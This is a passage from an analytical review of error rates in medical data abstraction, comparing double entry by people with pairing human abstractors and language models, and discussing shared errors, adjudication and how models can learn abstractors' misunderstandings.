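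For each trial, a student had to find only four numbers: how many people were in each of the two groups, and how many in each group had the side effect. Trial reports often give one set of figures for everyone assigned to a treatment and another for those who followed the protocol. The two sets are commonly confused, but the researchers did not count it as an error if a student used either one or a mixture of both.

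After finishing all twenty trials, 86 of the students formed 43 random pairs. Each pair compared their sheets, marked the disagreements and discussed them until they agreed.

| | One student | After the pair's discussion | Independent errors, perfect adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with any number wrong | 64.65% | 44.88% | – |
| Other trials with any number wrong | 59.90% | 39.54% | – |
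| Single numbers wrong, drug trials | 36.31% | 24.07% | 13.2% |
| Single numbers wrong, other trials | 34.14% | 20.81% | 11.7% |

The last column is the square of the first. It is blank for whole trials because squaring would be misleading. Two students can both get a trial wrong by making mistakes on different numbers, and comparing their sheets would reveal both mistakes. The comparison is fair for single numbers, and the pairs left almost twice as many errors as expected if the students' errors were independent.

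The participants were students reading in a foreign language, and their error rates were much higher than those in Li's trial. Students with experience of this kind of work got 28.9% of the numbers wrong on their own, compared with 39.1% for those without it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how professional abstractors perform, but the pattern of which errors the pairs fixed is more informative.

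Zhu and colleagues sorted the errors into two types. In a *numerical error*, the number itself is wrong. In a *mismatching error*, the student assigns the data to the wrong group. Comparing sheets reduced the share of trials with numerical errors from 52.12% to 29.54%. There was no sign that it reduced mismatching errors. The share of trials with those rose from 10.15% to 12.67%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on checking the figures and forgot to check which group they belonged to. Part of the rise may also come from counting each trial under only one type of error, because a trial with both types could have moved to the mismatching category once the pair had corrected its numbers.

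Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider using three extractors instead of two. A third would help when two people happen to make a mistake on the same number. But if an article's layout leads most readers to swap the groups, a third reader will probably swap them too.

### Shared mistakes or bad discussions?

A reader with a high error rate is also worse at catching another reader's errors, so some of the difference between typing and extraction would appear even if all errors were independent. To account for this, the following table compares the share of one reader's errors that would have survived if the two readers' errors were independent and every disagreement had been settled correctly with the share that did survive. The figures for Tang and colleagues combine the two sets of trials.

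| | One reader's error rate | Should survive | Did survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing forms (Kawado and colleagues) | 0.34% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Extracting from articles (Li) | about 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Extracting four numbers (Tang and colleagues) | 35% | 35% | 64% |

A second typist catches nearly nine errors in ten, while a second extractor removes between a quarter and about a third. The comparison is rough because Kawado's figure is the share of the first typist's errors that the check missed, while the other two compare error rates before and after reconciliation, which would include any new mistakes the pairs introduced.

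As with the typists, the formulas for shared errors give two extremes, assuming that readers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. If Li's pairs always settled their disagreements correctly, the correlation between their errors was about 0.69. If their errors were independent, they settled about a third of their disagreements wrongly. For Tang's students, the first extreme is a correlation of 0.44, and the second is 22% of disagreements settled wrongly.

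The truth is probably between these two extremes, both of which are much worse than for typing. There are good reasons to expect both shared errors and wrong decisions. In these trials, the two readers settled their own disagreements, with no outside adjudicator who might know a rule that neither of them knew. Two people reading the same article can also easily make the same kinds of error.

Omissions are the clearest example of an error that two readers can share without noticing. E and colleagues found that, for trial results, omissions were much more common (45%) than wrong values (5%). Two readers who both enter a wrong number may enter different ones, which reveals the error. But if neither notices that the article reports an outcome at six months, both leave the field blank and their entries match.

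Poor reporting also affects every reader of the article. Mathes and colleagues mention trials that do not clearly identify their main outcome, and trials that report whether a result was statistically significant but not its size. They also mention unfamiliar statistical methods, which can confuse even reviewers who know statistics well. In one set of Cochrane reviews, about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. Two readers with the same gap in their training could easily make the same mistake.

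More experienced readers do not always make fewer errors. Mathes and colleagues report an experiment by Horton and colleagues in which error rates were between about 24% and 28% at every level of experience. In the analysis by E and colleagues, the more experienced readers had about half the odds of an error on trial results. They seemed to do somewhat worse on the participants' characteristics at the start of the trial, with 42% higher odds of an error, although the confidence interval includes no difference. This hints that readers with different levels of experience find different things hard, which would help them catch each other's errors. But Li's pairs all combined a more experienced reader with a less experienced one, and they still left 15% of the items wrong.

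### Why blind reading loses its advantage

Repeating the work without seeing the first version is far better than checking that version when the task is typing data, but only slightly better when the task is extracting it. This seems to be because the two tasks produce different kinds of error.

Most typing errors are slips, and anyone who looks can see the right value. Catching them therefore depends on whether the second person looks at every field. Typing the form again forces them to, and a computer then compares the two versions. A person checking by eye or ear has to stay alert through long stretches without errors. Kawado's data had about one error per 290 fields. Garza and colleagues cite studies of human inspection in other industries that found error rates of 16.4% to 30.0%.

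Many extraction errors are misunderstandings. A second reader can look carefully at the right passage and come to the same wrong conclusion, even if they haven't seen the first reader's answer. Blind reading helps catch these errors only if the second reader understands the passage differently.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this removes the advantage. It uses Kawado's rates for slips, of which a blind second reader misses 11.7% and a checker misses 40.5%, and assumes that neither ever catches a misunderstanding. The split between slips and misunderstandings in the second row is invented.

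| 100 errors by the first reader | Left after blind re-entry | Left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 slips | 12 | 41 |
| 20 slips and 80 misunderstandings | 82 | 88 |

In the first row, checking leaves more than three times as many errors as blind re-entry. In the second row, it leaves 7% more, which happens to be about the relative difference between 16% and 15% in Li's trial. Buscemi's result, 22% more errors after verification, would fit a larger share of slips.

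Three other factors may also have narrowed the gap. In Li's verification arms, the checker was always the more experienced reader, so the person more likely to understand the article read it last. Checkers may also pay more attention when about one value in five is wrong than when almost all are right. And a blind second reading of an article produces many more disagreements than a second typing of a form, which gives the pair more chances to discard a right answer.

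Li's team concluded that independent abstraction may be necessary only for complex items. This makes sense if two readers understand a complex item differently and can work out who is right. If the item misleads both readers, the extra hour helps very little. A second person already catches most slips, so how much a language model could add as a blind second reader depends mainly on whether it misunderstands different things from the person.

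The evidence on whether people should check a draft is also limited, because the first reader in all these studies was another person. A checker may treat a model's draft differently.

### Fixing the instructions

Another approach is to prevent shared misunderstandings. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, report on a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal in which all data were abstracted from medical records. Abstractors at thirty US sites went through standard training before the study began, and they abstracted about 1,800 cases. Their guidelines specified where in the chart to look for each item, with second and third places to try if the first had nothing.

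During the study, the team also had more than 200 of the cases independently abstracted again as formal quality control. They looked for the cause of each error, and if it was an ambiguous instruction, they rewrote the instruction for every site.

The error rate was 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% of the fields that contained a value. Both are far below the 6.57% the researchers had found in the older literature. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, which covers the same study, reports that the rate fell by 0.51 percentage points with each additional round of quality control.

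This comparison has the same weakness as the pooled figures for typing. The study had no control group, and its fields may have been easier than those in the older studies, from 2008 or before. The fall over time is better evidence, though abstractors also improve with practice. The error counts come from a second abstraction, so they leave out identical errors made in both abstractions.

Still, the approach targets errors that reconciliation misses. If the guidelines don't specify whether to record the whole tumour or the invasive part, two readers may repeatedly make the same wrong choice. A single disagreement about this in the 200 cases is enough to show that the instruction is unclear, and the new wording then applies to all 1,800. Few projects seem to work this way. Garza and colleagues cite a review of recent studies based on record abstraction in which only 3 articles (8.3%) reported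 measuring and controlling the error rate.

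## Do language models and human abstractors make different mistakes?

A model that reads a record without seeing the person's answers can correct the person only on fields where the person is wrong and the model is right. To count those fields, researchers have to sort every field into one of four groups: both right, only the person wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Amoei and colleagues, who study diagnosis, know of no published four-way count for clinicians and a model on a hospital's own cases. Researchers who compare models with people on record abstraction usually report only the model's accuracy, sometimes the person's, and a description of typical mistakes.

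### Forty-nine ultrasound reports

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) address the question most directly in *Who Fails Where?* They conclude that models and people have complementary error patterns. (This is Haiyi Li, not the Li whose trial compared 26 pairs of extractors.) They studied ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. A specialist clinic in Canada supplied 49 reports with the patients' identities removed. Each reader had to fill in 185 fields per report, or 9,065 in all. The paper classes 157 of the 185 fields as categories with fixed options, 19 as text, 6 as numbers and 2 as dates. These add up to 184, and the paper does not explain the missing field.

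The human reader was a clinical research assistant. The three models were small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card, so the reports could stay on site. An expert sonographer labelled the reports to create the reference standard, and the team double-checked the labels.

| Reader | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between reports | Wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|---|
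| Research assistant | 98.40% | 2.13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.02% | 6.87 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.53% | 4.58 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.89% | 4.68 | 39 |

The best model got 97.3% of dates, 92.7% of numbers, 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of categories right. It had trouble with negated findings and with matching a report's wording to the right term on a list. Text and category answers had to match the reference exactly, apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation, so some of the model's errors may be synonyms that a clinician would accept.

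The research assistant's errors were "rarely clinical misinterpretations". A common error was reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but failing to split them across the three fields the database required.

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues told the best model which seven fields mattered most clinically. Its average accuracy rose from 87.0% with the ordinary prompt to 88.8%, a small gain compared with the variation between reports. They infer that the errors reflect the model's limitations rather than gaps in its instructions. But telling a model that a field is important doesn't explain how to fill it in. Explicit rules for negated findings and synonyms might have helped more, as rewritten guidelines seem to have helped the abstractors in the study of newborns.

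### Are these errors complementary?

The paper does not report human accuracy by field type or how many fields the model and the research assistant both got wrong. The model was most accurate on dates, but even that accuracy was below the research assistant's average over all fields. So the published figures do not show that the model did better on any type of field.

The model may still have done better than the assistant on numbers. With six number fields per report and an error rate of 7.3%, the model made about 0.44 number errors per report. The assistant made about three errors of all kinds per report. If more than 15% of those were in number fields, the assistant did worse on numbers. That is quite likely because one unsplit measurement can make up to three fields wrong. One such mistake per report would be enough to explain the assistant's whole error rate.

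But the model sometimes made this mistake too. Li and colleagues list incomplete splitting of measurements among its remaining errors, but don't say whether it happened on the same reports.

The share of the assistant's errors that the model would catch depends on the type of field they were in. Assuming the two readers' errors are independent within each type, the model would repeat about 7% of the assistant's errors if they were all in number fields and about 23% if they were all in category fields.

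Even with a full breakdown of both readers' errors, we would not know for certain how much those errors overlap. In this invented example, a person and a model have exactly opposite weaknesses.

| | 100 date fields | 100 text fields | All 200 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by the person | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong by the model | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Fewest possible shared errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most possible shared errors | 2 | 2 | 4 |

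If two of the dates are smudged and two of the sentences are ambiguous, both readers might get all four wrong. Their error correlation would then be 0.29. If they shared no errors, it would be −0.06, but a chart of accuracy by field type would look the same, showing two readers with opposite strengths. Opposite strengths limit how many errors the readers can share, but they don't make the errors independent. These readers can share at most 4 of their 12 errors, whereas two readers with the same strengths could share all 12.

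The figures by field type also don't match the reported overall accuracy of 86.02%. Weighted by the number of fields of each type, they average only 78.3%, and the unlisted 185th field is too small a share to close the gap. Li and colleagues do not explain it. The overall figure may count each of the four types equally, which would give a close 86.8%, but the paper defines overall accuracy as an average across fields. The figures by type may instead leave out some fields, such as those with nothing to record. The ranking of the types may well be right, but the percentages are uncertain.

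### What would this pair gain from double entry?

Suppose a project used the research assistant and the best model as a blind pair. The results below come from applying the formulas for shared errors to this pair at three values of the error correlation *r*, assuming that when both are wrong they give the same wrong value. With these two error rates, *r* cannot exceed 0.32, because at that value the model already repeats all of the assistant's errors.

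| Per report | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Disagreements to settle | 28 | 26 | 23 |
| Assistant's errors that the model catches | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Adjudicator's break-even error rate | 9.1% | 6.6% | 0% |

The last row is the share of disagreements that an adjudicator can settle wrongly before the database becomes worse than the assistant's work alone.

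If the errors are independent and the adjudicator is perfect, the pair leaves 0.4 wrong fields per report instead of 3. But the assistant is right in about 25 of the 28 disagreements, so an adjudicator who always sided with it would be wrong only 9% of the time. An adjudicator who is wrong more often than that leaves more errors than the assistant would alone. Staying below 9% is difficult. If the typists' errors in Kawado and colleagues' experiment were independent, whoever settled the flagged errors got about 11% of them wrong, even though the task was only copying.

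The adjudicator would also have to settle about 1,370 disagreements across the 49 reports, which would correct at most about 125 of the assistant's errors. The work would be uneven because the model scored below 65% on a few reports, getting at least 65 fields wrong in each. Li and colleagues traced these failures to unusual formatting and to reports full of negated or conditional findings.

In the earlier example, two equally accurate readers made errors with a correlation of 0.3, and the second reader still caught 65% of the first reader's errors. Here the model would catch only about 4% of the assistant's errors. When one reader makes almost nine times as many errors as the other, even a modest correlation can mean that the less accurate reader also gets wrong nearly every item the more accurate reader gets wrong.

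The case for pairing is even weaker if the model's true accuracy is 78.3% rather than 86.02%. With independent errors, the readers would disagree on about 42 fields per report, and the adjudicator could get at most about 5.5% of those disagreements wrong.

Most of this difficulty arises because the model is less accurate than the research assistant. If a model were as accurate as the assistant and made independent errors, the two would disagree on only about six fields per report, and the adjudicator would only have to be right more than half the time.

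### Stronger models

*General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted 45 facts from each of 50 hospital discharge summaries about liver disease. The model got 99.24% of the 2,250 values right, a higher accuracy than the research assistant's, though on a different task. It made about 17 errors, all of them on 10 of the 45 facts. In two cases, it misidentified the cause of the disease in a way that could have affected treatment.

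The study used simulated summaries, designed to be as varied as real ones, and took the consensus of human reviewers as its reference standard. The consensus was therefore correct by definition, so the study has no human errors to cross-tabulate with the model's. If the model made the same mistake as the consensus, its answer was counted as correct. The 99.24% figure is evidence that the model agrees very well with careful reviewers, but not that it would catch their errors.

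Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used real patients' records and got a less impressive result in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. They worked with a US registry of heart catheter procedures, which has definitions for hundreds of questions and certified abstractors to answer them. Two abstractors independently answered 232 questions about 25 patients, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The researchers gave the same questions to two of Anthropic's models, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex ones and Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones. The models' answers matched the abstractors' consensus exactly 87% of the time and partly matched it another 2% of the time.

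Before looking at the models' answers, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. The models' accuracy was 96.1% on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, 76.6% on clinical interpretation, and 62.0% on the timing of events. They did worst on the reason for the procedure (12%) and the date and time of arrival (20%). The models could decline to answer when unsure, but they did so only 1% of the time.

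Matheson and colleagues argue that these questions were difficult for the models rather than ambiguous. They reason that the two abstractors would often have disagreed on ambiguous questions, yet they agreed on about 98% of answers overall. But 98% agreement leaves about 84 disagreements, and the two worst questions account for only 50 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed about every patient on both questions and still reached 98%. The researchers acknowledge that easy questions raise the overall figure. They did not record human agreement by category or cross-tabulate errors, so nobody can tell whether the abstractors and the models struggled with the same questions. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and the other two advise it.

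### The hard fields are different in each study

The model in the endometriosis study did best on dates, whereas those in the heart registry did worst on them. Posta and colleagues found a third pattern with a system that processed 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports.

| Model accuracy | Endometriosis ultrasound | Heart registry | Hungarian pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 97.3% | 62.0% | 98.1% (year of surgery) |
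| Numbers | 92.7% | 90.1% (laboratory and physical measurements) | 78.1% (tumour size) |
| Categories | 77.3% | 94.9% (whether a condition is present), 76.6% (clinical interpretation) | 95.6% (how far the main tumour has grown), 87.5% (tumour type) |

How hard an item is to extract seems to depend more on what the reader has to do to find the answer than on the answer's format. Someone looking for the year of surgery in one pathology report has few candidates to choose from, whereas a patient's time of arrival at a hospital can be recorded differently in the ambulance handover, the triage note and the nursing record. Body weight was among the harder questions for the models in the heart registry, with an accuracy of 72%, even though it sounds like simple copying. Tumour size was difficult in the pathology reports, often because a report gave several diameters.

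A project therefore can't assume from the endometriosis study that its own model will be reliable on numbers and dates. It would also need to know how accurate its own abstractors are on each field. Posta and colleagues used their manually curated database as the reference standard, so they report no separate human error rate and no cross-tabulation of human and model errors.

The curators may have left out many values that the model found in the reports. The database had no tumour size for 316 patients, and the model supplied one for 289 of them. It also supplied 713 of 1,136 missing tumour stages. But nobody checked these values against the reports, and some may be invented or measurements of the wrong thing.

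### Different patients, different gaps

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found different gaps in human and model data. The study compared two ways of building a database of breast cancer operations at Korean hospitals. Surgeons abstracted 1,366 cases directly from the hospitals' record systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, processed 1,734 cases from extracts that a data warehouse had already sorted and de-identified.

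| Missing values | Surgeons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| Lymph node assessment | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| HER2 status (a protein that guides treatment) | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Cancer stage | 3.1% | 12.2% |

The model more often left out the stage, which may require a reader to combine several findings, while the surgeons more often left out single measurements. The model also combined the information correctly for only 138 of the 260 patients who had more than one operation.

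These figures look complementary, but they can't show whether either reader would have caught what the other missed, because the researchers never matched the two versions patient by patient. They do report a measure of agreement between the groups, and for age it is 0.013, where 1 would be perfect. Surgeons and models are not that likely to disagree about a patient's age, so the calculation must have paired up different patients, and the errors can't be cross-tabulated from such data.

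The model's data included 41 deaths, compared with 11 in the surgeons' data, even though the surgeons' follow-up was three months longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that tired reviewers may have overlooked deaths recorded in scattered parts of the chart, but say further research is needed to confirm that the extra deaths were real. Differences between the patients or the source data could also explain part of the gap.

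To check accuracy, four surgeons reviewed 900 values from each group and found 83 errors by the model and none by the surgeon abstractors. This is hard to reconcile with the missing tumour sizes. Either the sizes were not in those patients' charts, or the reviewers did not count missing values as errors. Two of the four reviewers had helped curate the study's data.

### When people disagree with each other

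The research assistant in the endometriosis study was unusually accurate compared with the abstractors in older studies. Koevorden and colleagues studied a task on which people did much worse. Two physicians and an open-source model extracted 29 kinds of information from 1,482 pages about 60 patients with head and neck cancer. The physicians disagreed with each other on 29% of the values.

If a field has only one right answer, at least one of two readers who disagree must be wrong, so the physicians' error rates must average at least 14.5%, half the rate at which they disagreed. That figure would be lower if some of the disagreements were only differences in wording or detail, as they may have been. The model's accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics, so its error rate was roughly in the same range as a physician's. A physician and this model could gain much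 more from double entry than the research assistant could from a small model.

Any gain would again depend on how much the model's errors overlap with the physicians'. Six experts compared the model's values with the physicians' consensus, without knowing which was which, and sorted the mismatches into incorrect, incomplete, missing, invented and excessively detailed answers. Invented answers made up only 0.16% of the values. This breakdown describes the model's errors well, but the abstract includes no similar one for either physician and no cross-tabulation of physician and model errors. The researchers would have had the data for a cross-tabulation, since each physician's original answer can be compared with the consensus and with the model's answer.

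*Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction*, from the health data company Tempus, had a similar design. Two abstractors and two models read the records of 222 lung cancer patients. The study measured agreement rather than errors.

### Going back to the disagreements

Some researchers have checked disagreements between models and human reviewers against the source to find out which was right. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025), Goodman, Robinson and colleagues studied whether hospital patients had lived in a nursing home or similar facility during the past year. Five reviewers split up 1,067 admission notes at Johns Hopkins Hospital, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the same notes. The model and the reviewers disagreed on 44 notes.

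When the researchers reread those notes, they found that the model had been right about 37 of them. In 35 of the 37, the reviewer had missed that the patient had lived in a facility. Including the patients both had identified, the reviewers had found 46 of at least 81 residents and the model had found 80.

The reviewers and the model also tended to make opposite errors. The reviewers overlooked mentions of a facility, while the model was more likely to report one where there was none. At a second group of hospitals, it wrongly counted retirement communities for independent people and recommendations that a patient move to a facility in the future. In a yes-or-no field, these two errors can't occur for the same patient, because the first requires that the patient lived in a facility and the second that the patient did not.

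This is good evidence that a model can catch many human errors, but it doesn't show how many the model would miss. Goodman and colleagues reread only the notes on which the reviewer and the model disagreed, so every human error they found was one that the model had avoided. This method would make any two readers look complementary. If both the reviewer and the model overlooked an obscure facility name, the note stayed among the 1,023 on which they agreed. The researchers recognised this problem and did not adjust the model's accuracy figures for the human errors they had found.

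*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with a field that needs more judgement. The Charlson index scores how seriously ill a patient is from other diseases, based on 17 categories. Three clinicians each scored 200 patients from free-text lists of diagnoses in German, then agreed on a consensus score for each patient. Each pair of clinicians gave the same score for 84% to 89% of patients. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with written guidelines, matched the consensus for 78.5%.

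That left 43 disagreements. On review, the consensus was right in 22, the model was right in 11, and in 10 the diagnosis list was too vague to tell which was right. A list might mention kidney failure, for example, without giving its severity. So the model caught errors in 5.5% of all the patients' scores, even though three people had already agreed on them. For OpenAI's GPT-5 without guidelines, the consensus was right in 22 disagreements, the model was right in 17, and 12 were undecided.

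The three clinicians who judged these disagreements had also set the consensus, and they knew which score was theirs, so they may have judged it too generously. They did not recheck the patients on whom the model and the consensus agreed, so, like Goodman and colleagues, they can count the cases where only one side was wrong but not the cases where both were.

### Do they find the same fields hard?

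Without a count of shared errors, the next best evidence is whether people and models do badly on the same fields or patients. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction (2025)* compares model scores on individual fields with how well human readers agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is best. Both figures were high for the amount of tumour in the lymph nodes of melanoma patients (0.98 for the model and 0.97 for people) and low for the reason a doctor had requested a pathology report (0.48 and 0.47).

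Other fields were hard mainly for models. On whether a melanoma report had been revised, the model scored 0.30, while people's agreement was 0.59. On abnormalities in one type of brain scan, the model scored 0.59 and people's agreement was 0.77. When a model and a person disagree on fields like these, the person is usually right. For a model to correct the person, it has to do better than people on that field.

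These comparisons are also only averages for each field. The people and the model might get the request reason wrong on different reports. But if some reports don't give a clear reason, both would fail on those same reports.

Borcard and colleagues found a similar pattern. They divided patients into four equal groups using a standard grade of overall health that anaesthetists assign before surgery. In the healthiest group, the clinicians agreed completely, and the best model matched their consensus 98% of the time. In the sickest group, the clinicians agreed least, and the model's accuracy fell to 56%. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts shared errors in this situation.

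Amoei and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence from diagnosis. On 2,133 written cases, models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. That is a reason to prefer pairing a person with a model over pairing two models. A project that already uses two human abstractors would need to compare a person paired with a model against two people on the same records.

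## Why might a model and a person make the same mistake?

*Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to count shared mistakes. The researchers gave 52 consultation notes to a medical physicist, a physician and Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and asked each to name the part of the body that would receive radiation. They compared the answers with the treatment each patient received. No answer was completely wrong, but the model was partly wrong for 8 patients, the physicist for 9 and the physician for 3.

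| Pair | Both right | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and physicist | 39 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Model and physician | 44 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Physicist and physician | 43 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The physician got three patients wrong, and the model and the physicist both got the same three wrong. If the model's eight mistakes had been spread across patients at random, the chance of their including all three would have been about 1 in 400. The error correlation was 0.37 between the model and the physicist, 0.58 between the model and the physician, and 0.54 between the two people. With so few mistakes, one patient more or less would change these figures a lot, but they provide little evidence that the model was a more independent reader than a second person.

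For one patient, all three readers listed the prostate along with two sites in the spine. The doctors had been considering the prostate when they wrote the note, but a biopsy later found no active cancer there. For another patient, all three named the rectum and left out the nearby lymph nodes. Comparing the three readings would not have flagged either patient, because the answers matched. The model and the physicist both added a second brain lesion that one note mentioned but nobody treated. All three readers also gave incomplete answers for a patient with tonsil cancer.

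These mistakes seem to come mostly from the notes. A reader who reported the first note accurately would still be wrong about the treatment.

### The record is wrong or contradicts itself

Doctors often write today's note by copying yesterday's and editing it. A sentence they forget to edit can then be false. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in an intensive care unit at one US hospital. Copied text made up 42% of the junior doctors' progress notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. A single reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against laboratory results, medication records, radiology reports and orders, and found 521 errors. Of the 173 notes, 86% had at least one error.

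A person and a model can make the same mistake when the note they both rely on is wrong. One note read "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the past 24 hours. Another listed dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, as being stopped when the team had restarted it. If a study needs to know whether that patient was on dobutamine that day, a person and a model who both rely on the progress note will enter "no", however differently they read, because the sentence is clear.

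A person and a model may both repeat a false sentence from a clinical note, though a reader who opens the medication record can get the right answer. Whether they share this kind of mistake therefore depends largely on which documents each sees. If a project gives both the same few notes, perhaps to make the comparison fair, both will see the same false sentences.

Copying also makes false statements more common in the chart. If a doctor writes the wrong date for a stroke on Monday and the team copies it forward daily until Friday, the chart contains the wrong date five times and perhaps the right one once, in the ambulance record. A tired abstractor may well take the repeated date, and a program that runs a model on one piece of the chart at a time and keeps the most frequent answer will do the same. Correct facts can also be hard to find in long notes. *Electronic Health Record Workflows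 in Acute Care Surgery* (2026) quotes a junior doctor who had recorded the removal of a feeding tube but had to scroll down the note to show an observer where.

When parts of a record contradict each other, a person and a model may choose different values. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026), conflicts between the narrative notes and the structured parts of the chart sometimes gave the system wrong or missing values. If the record gives the same wrong value throughout, neither reader can extract the right one, and a reference standard taken from that record will count the wrong value as correct.

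### The field definition allows two readings

When Goodman and colleagues ran their original prompt on notes from the University of Maryland Medical System, the model appeared to report 21 long-term care stays that had not happened. Six of the patients lived in independent-living retirement communities, and two had stayed in addiction treatment facilities or group recovery homes. Someone who knew only the field's name, "long-term care facility", could reasonably count some of these. The human reviewers had not counted them, so the disagreement revealed the problem. If the reviewers had interpreted the field in the same way, their answers would have matched the model's and nobody would have rechecked them.

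An unclear definition produces both disagreements and shared errors, and the number of each depends on how many readers misinterpret it. Suppose readers choose an interpretation independently. If half of them choose the wrong one, two readers will disagree 50% of the time and both be wrong 25% of the time. If nine in ten choose the wrong one, two readers will disagree only 18% of the time and both be wrong 81% of the time. A definition that misleads nearly everyone is therefore harder to spot than one that divides readers evenly, even though it causes far more shared errors.

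The best evidence that people and models have trouble with the same texts comes from political science. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled every text separately, using the same instructions. The researchers counted a text as hard for people if two of them disagreed on it, and then compared each model's label with the third person's. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the third person 89% of the time on texts the other two agreed on, and 66% of the time on texts they disagreed on. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that people disagreed on.

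The researchers then rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too, although two of the smaller, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Similarly, quality control in the newborn study led to better guidelines. But Nakamura and colleagues had no reference standard, so their results show shared difficulty, not how often a person and a model made the same mistake.

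Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule such as coding every unclear text as zero may increase agreement while making the data less valid. For example, if a study tells readers to enter "non-smoker" whenever the chart does not mention smoking, a person and a model could both follow the rule perfectly and be wrong about every smoker whose doctor didn't ask.

### Training averages out slips but keeps misunderstandings

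A model can also learn a mistake from people, because it is trained to predict the labels they have given. If 95 out of 100 abstractors code a tumour as 014 and the other five make various typing mistakes, 014 becomes by far the most likely answer. A model that gives its most likely answer is in effect taking a majority vote among the abstractors. *Transcendence* (2024) uses this argument to explain how a model that learns from many people can outperform all of them.

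A model can be much more accurate than the people it learns from when they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated 100 "experts", each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writings answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because each expert had different false beliefs and these cancelled out. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found something similar with images of handwritten digits. Networks learned well even with 20 unreliable labels for every reliable one, as long as the right label remained slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

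Mistakes often cluster. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly criticizes much machine learning research for treating labelling errors as random, even though some items are harder than others and some annotators are less reliable.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters. The researchers trained "student" models on labels from a weaker model and compared sets of labels that were equally accurate. When the mistakes were random, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When the mistakes followed a pattern that the students could easily reproduce, they improved little and agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right, which means they had learned the mistakes. The students also learned mistakes quickly when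 the researchers put all of them in the labels for the longest texts. Clinical abstractors might produce a similar pattern if they stop reading carefully when a chart is very long.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect double data entry. As before, a person gets 657 of 10,000 fields wrong. Of these errors, 297 are random slips, and 360 come from a coding rule that some abstractors misunderstand. An ideal model learns from many such abstractors and always gives the majority's answer.

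| | 60% of abstractors misunderstand the rule (600 fields) | 40% misunderstand it (900 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the person | 657 | 657 |
| Errors by the model | 600 | 0 |
| Person's errors that a second person gets right | 432 | 503 |
| Person's errors that the model gets right | 297 | 657 |

If most abstractors understand the rule, the model gets the field right every time, which makes it a much better second reader than another person. If most misunderstand it, the model always makes the mistake, while a second person would get the field right 40% of the time. The model is slightly more accurate than the person in the first column, but it is still the worse second reader.

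Real models don't follow the majority of annotators this exactly, and they also make mistakes that no annotator made. But the calculation shows why shared training should matter more for errors of interpretation than for copying errors. Most annotators can misunderstand a rule in the same way, which makes their wrong answer the majority answer, but hardly any single typing mistake is common enough for that to happen.

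### Three ways to learn the same mistake

A model's mistakes are most closely tied to its reviewers' mistakes when a hospital tunes the model on labels from its own abstractors and then asks the same abstractors to review its answers. If they have been recording the size of the whole tumour when they should record only the invasive part, the model will learn to do the same, and its answer of 037 will look right to them. Tuning can also mean revising the prompt until the model's answers match the labels, without changing the model itself.

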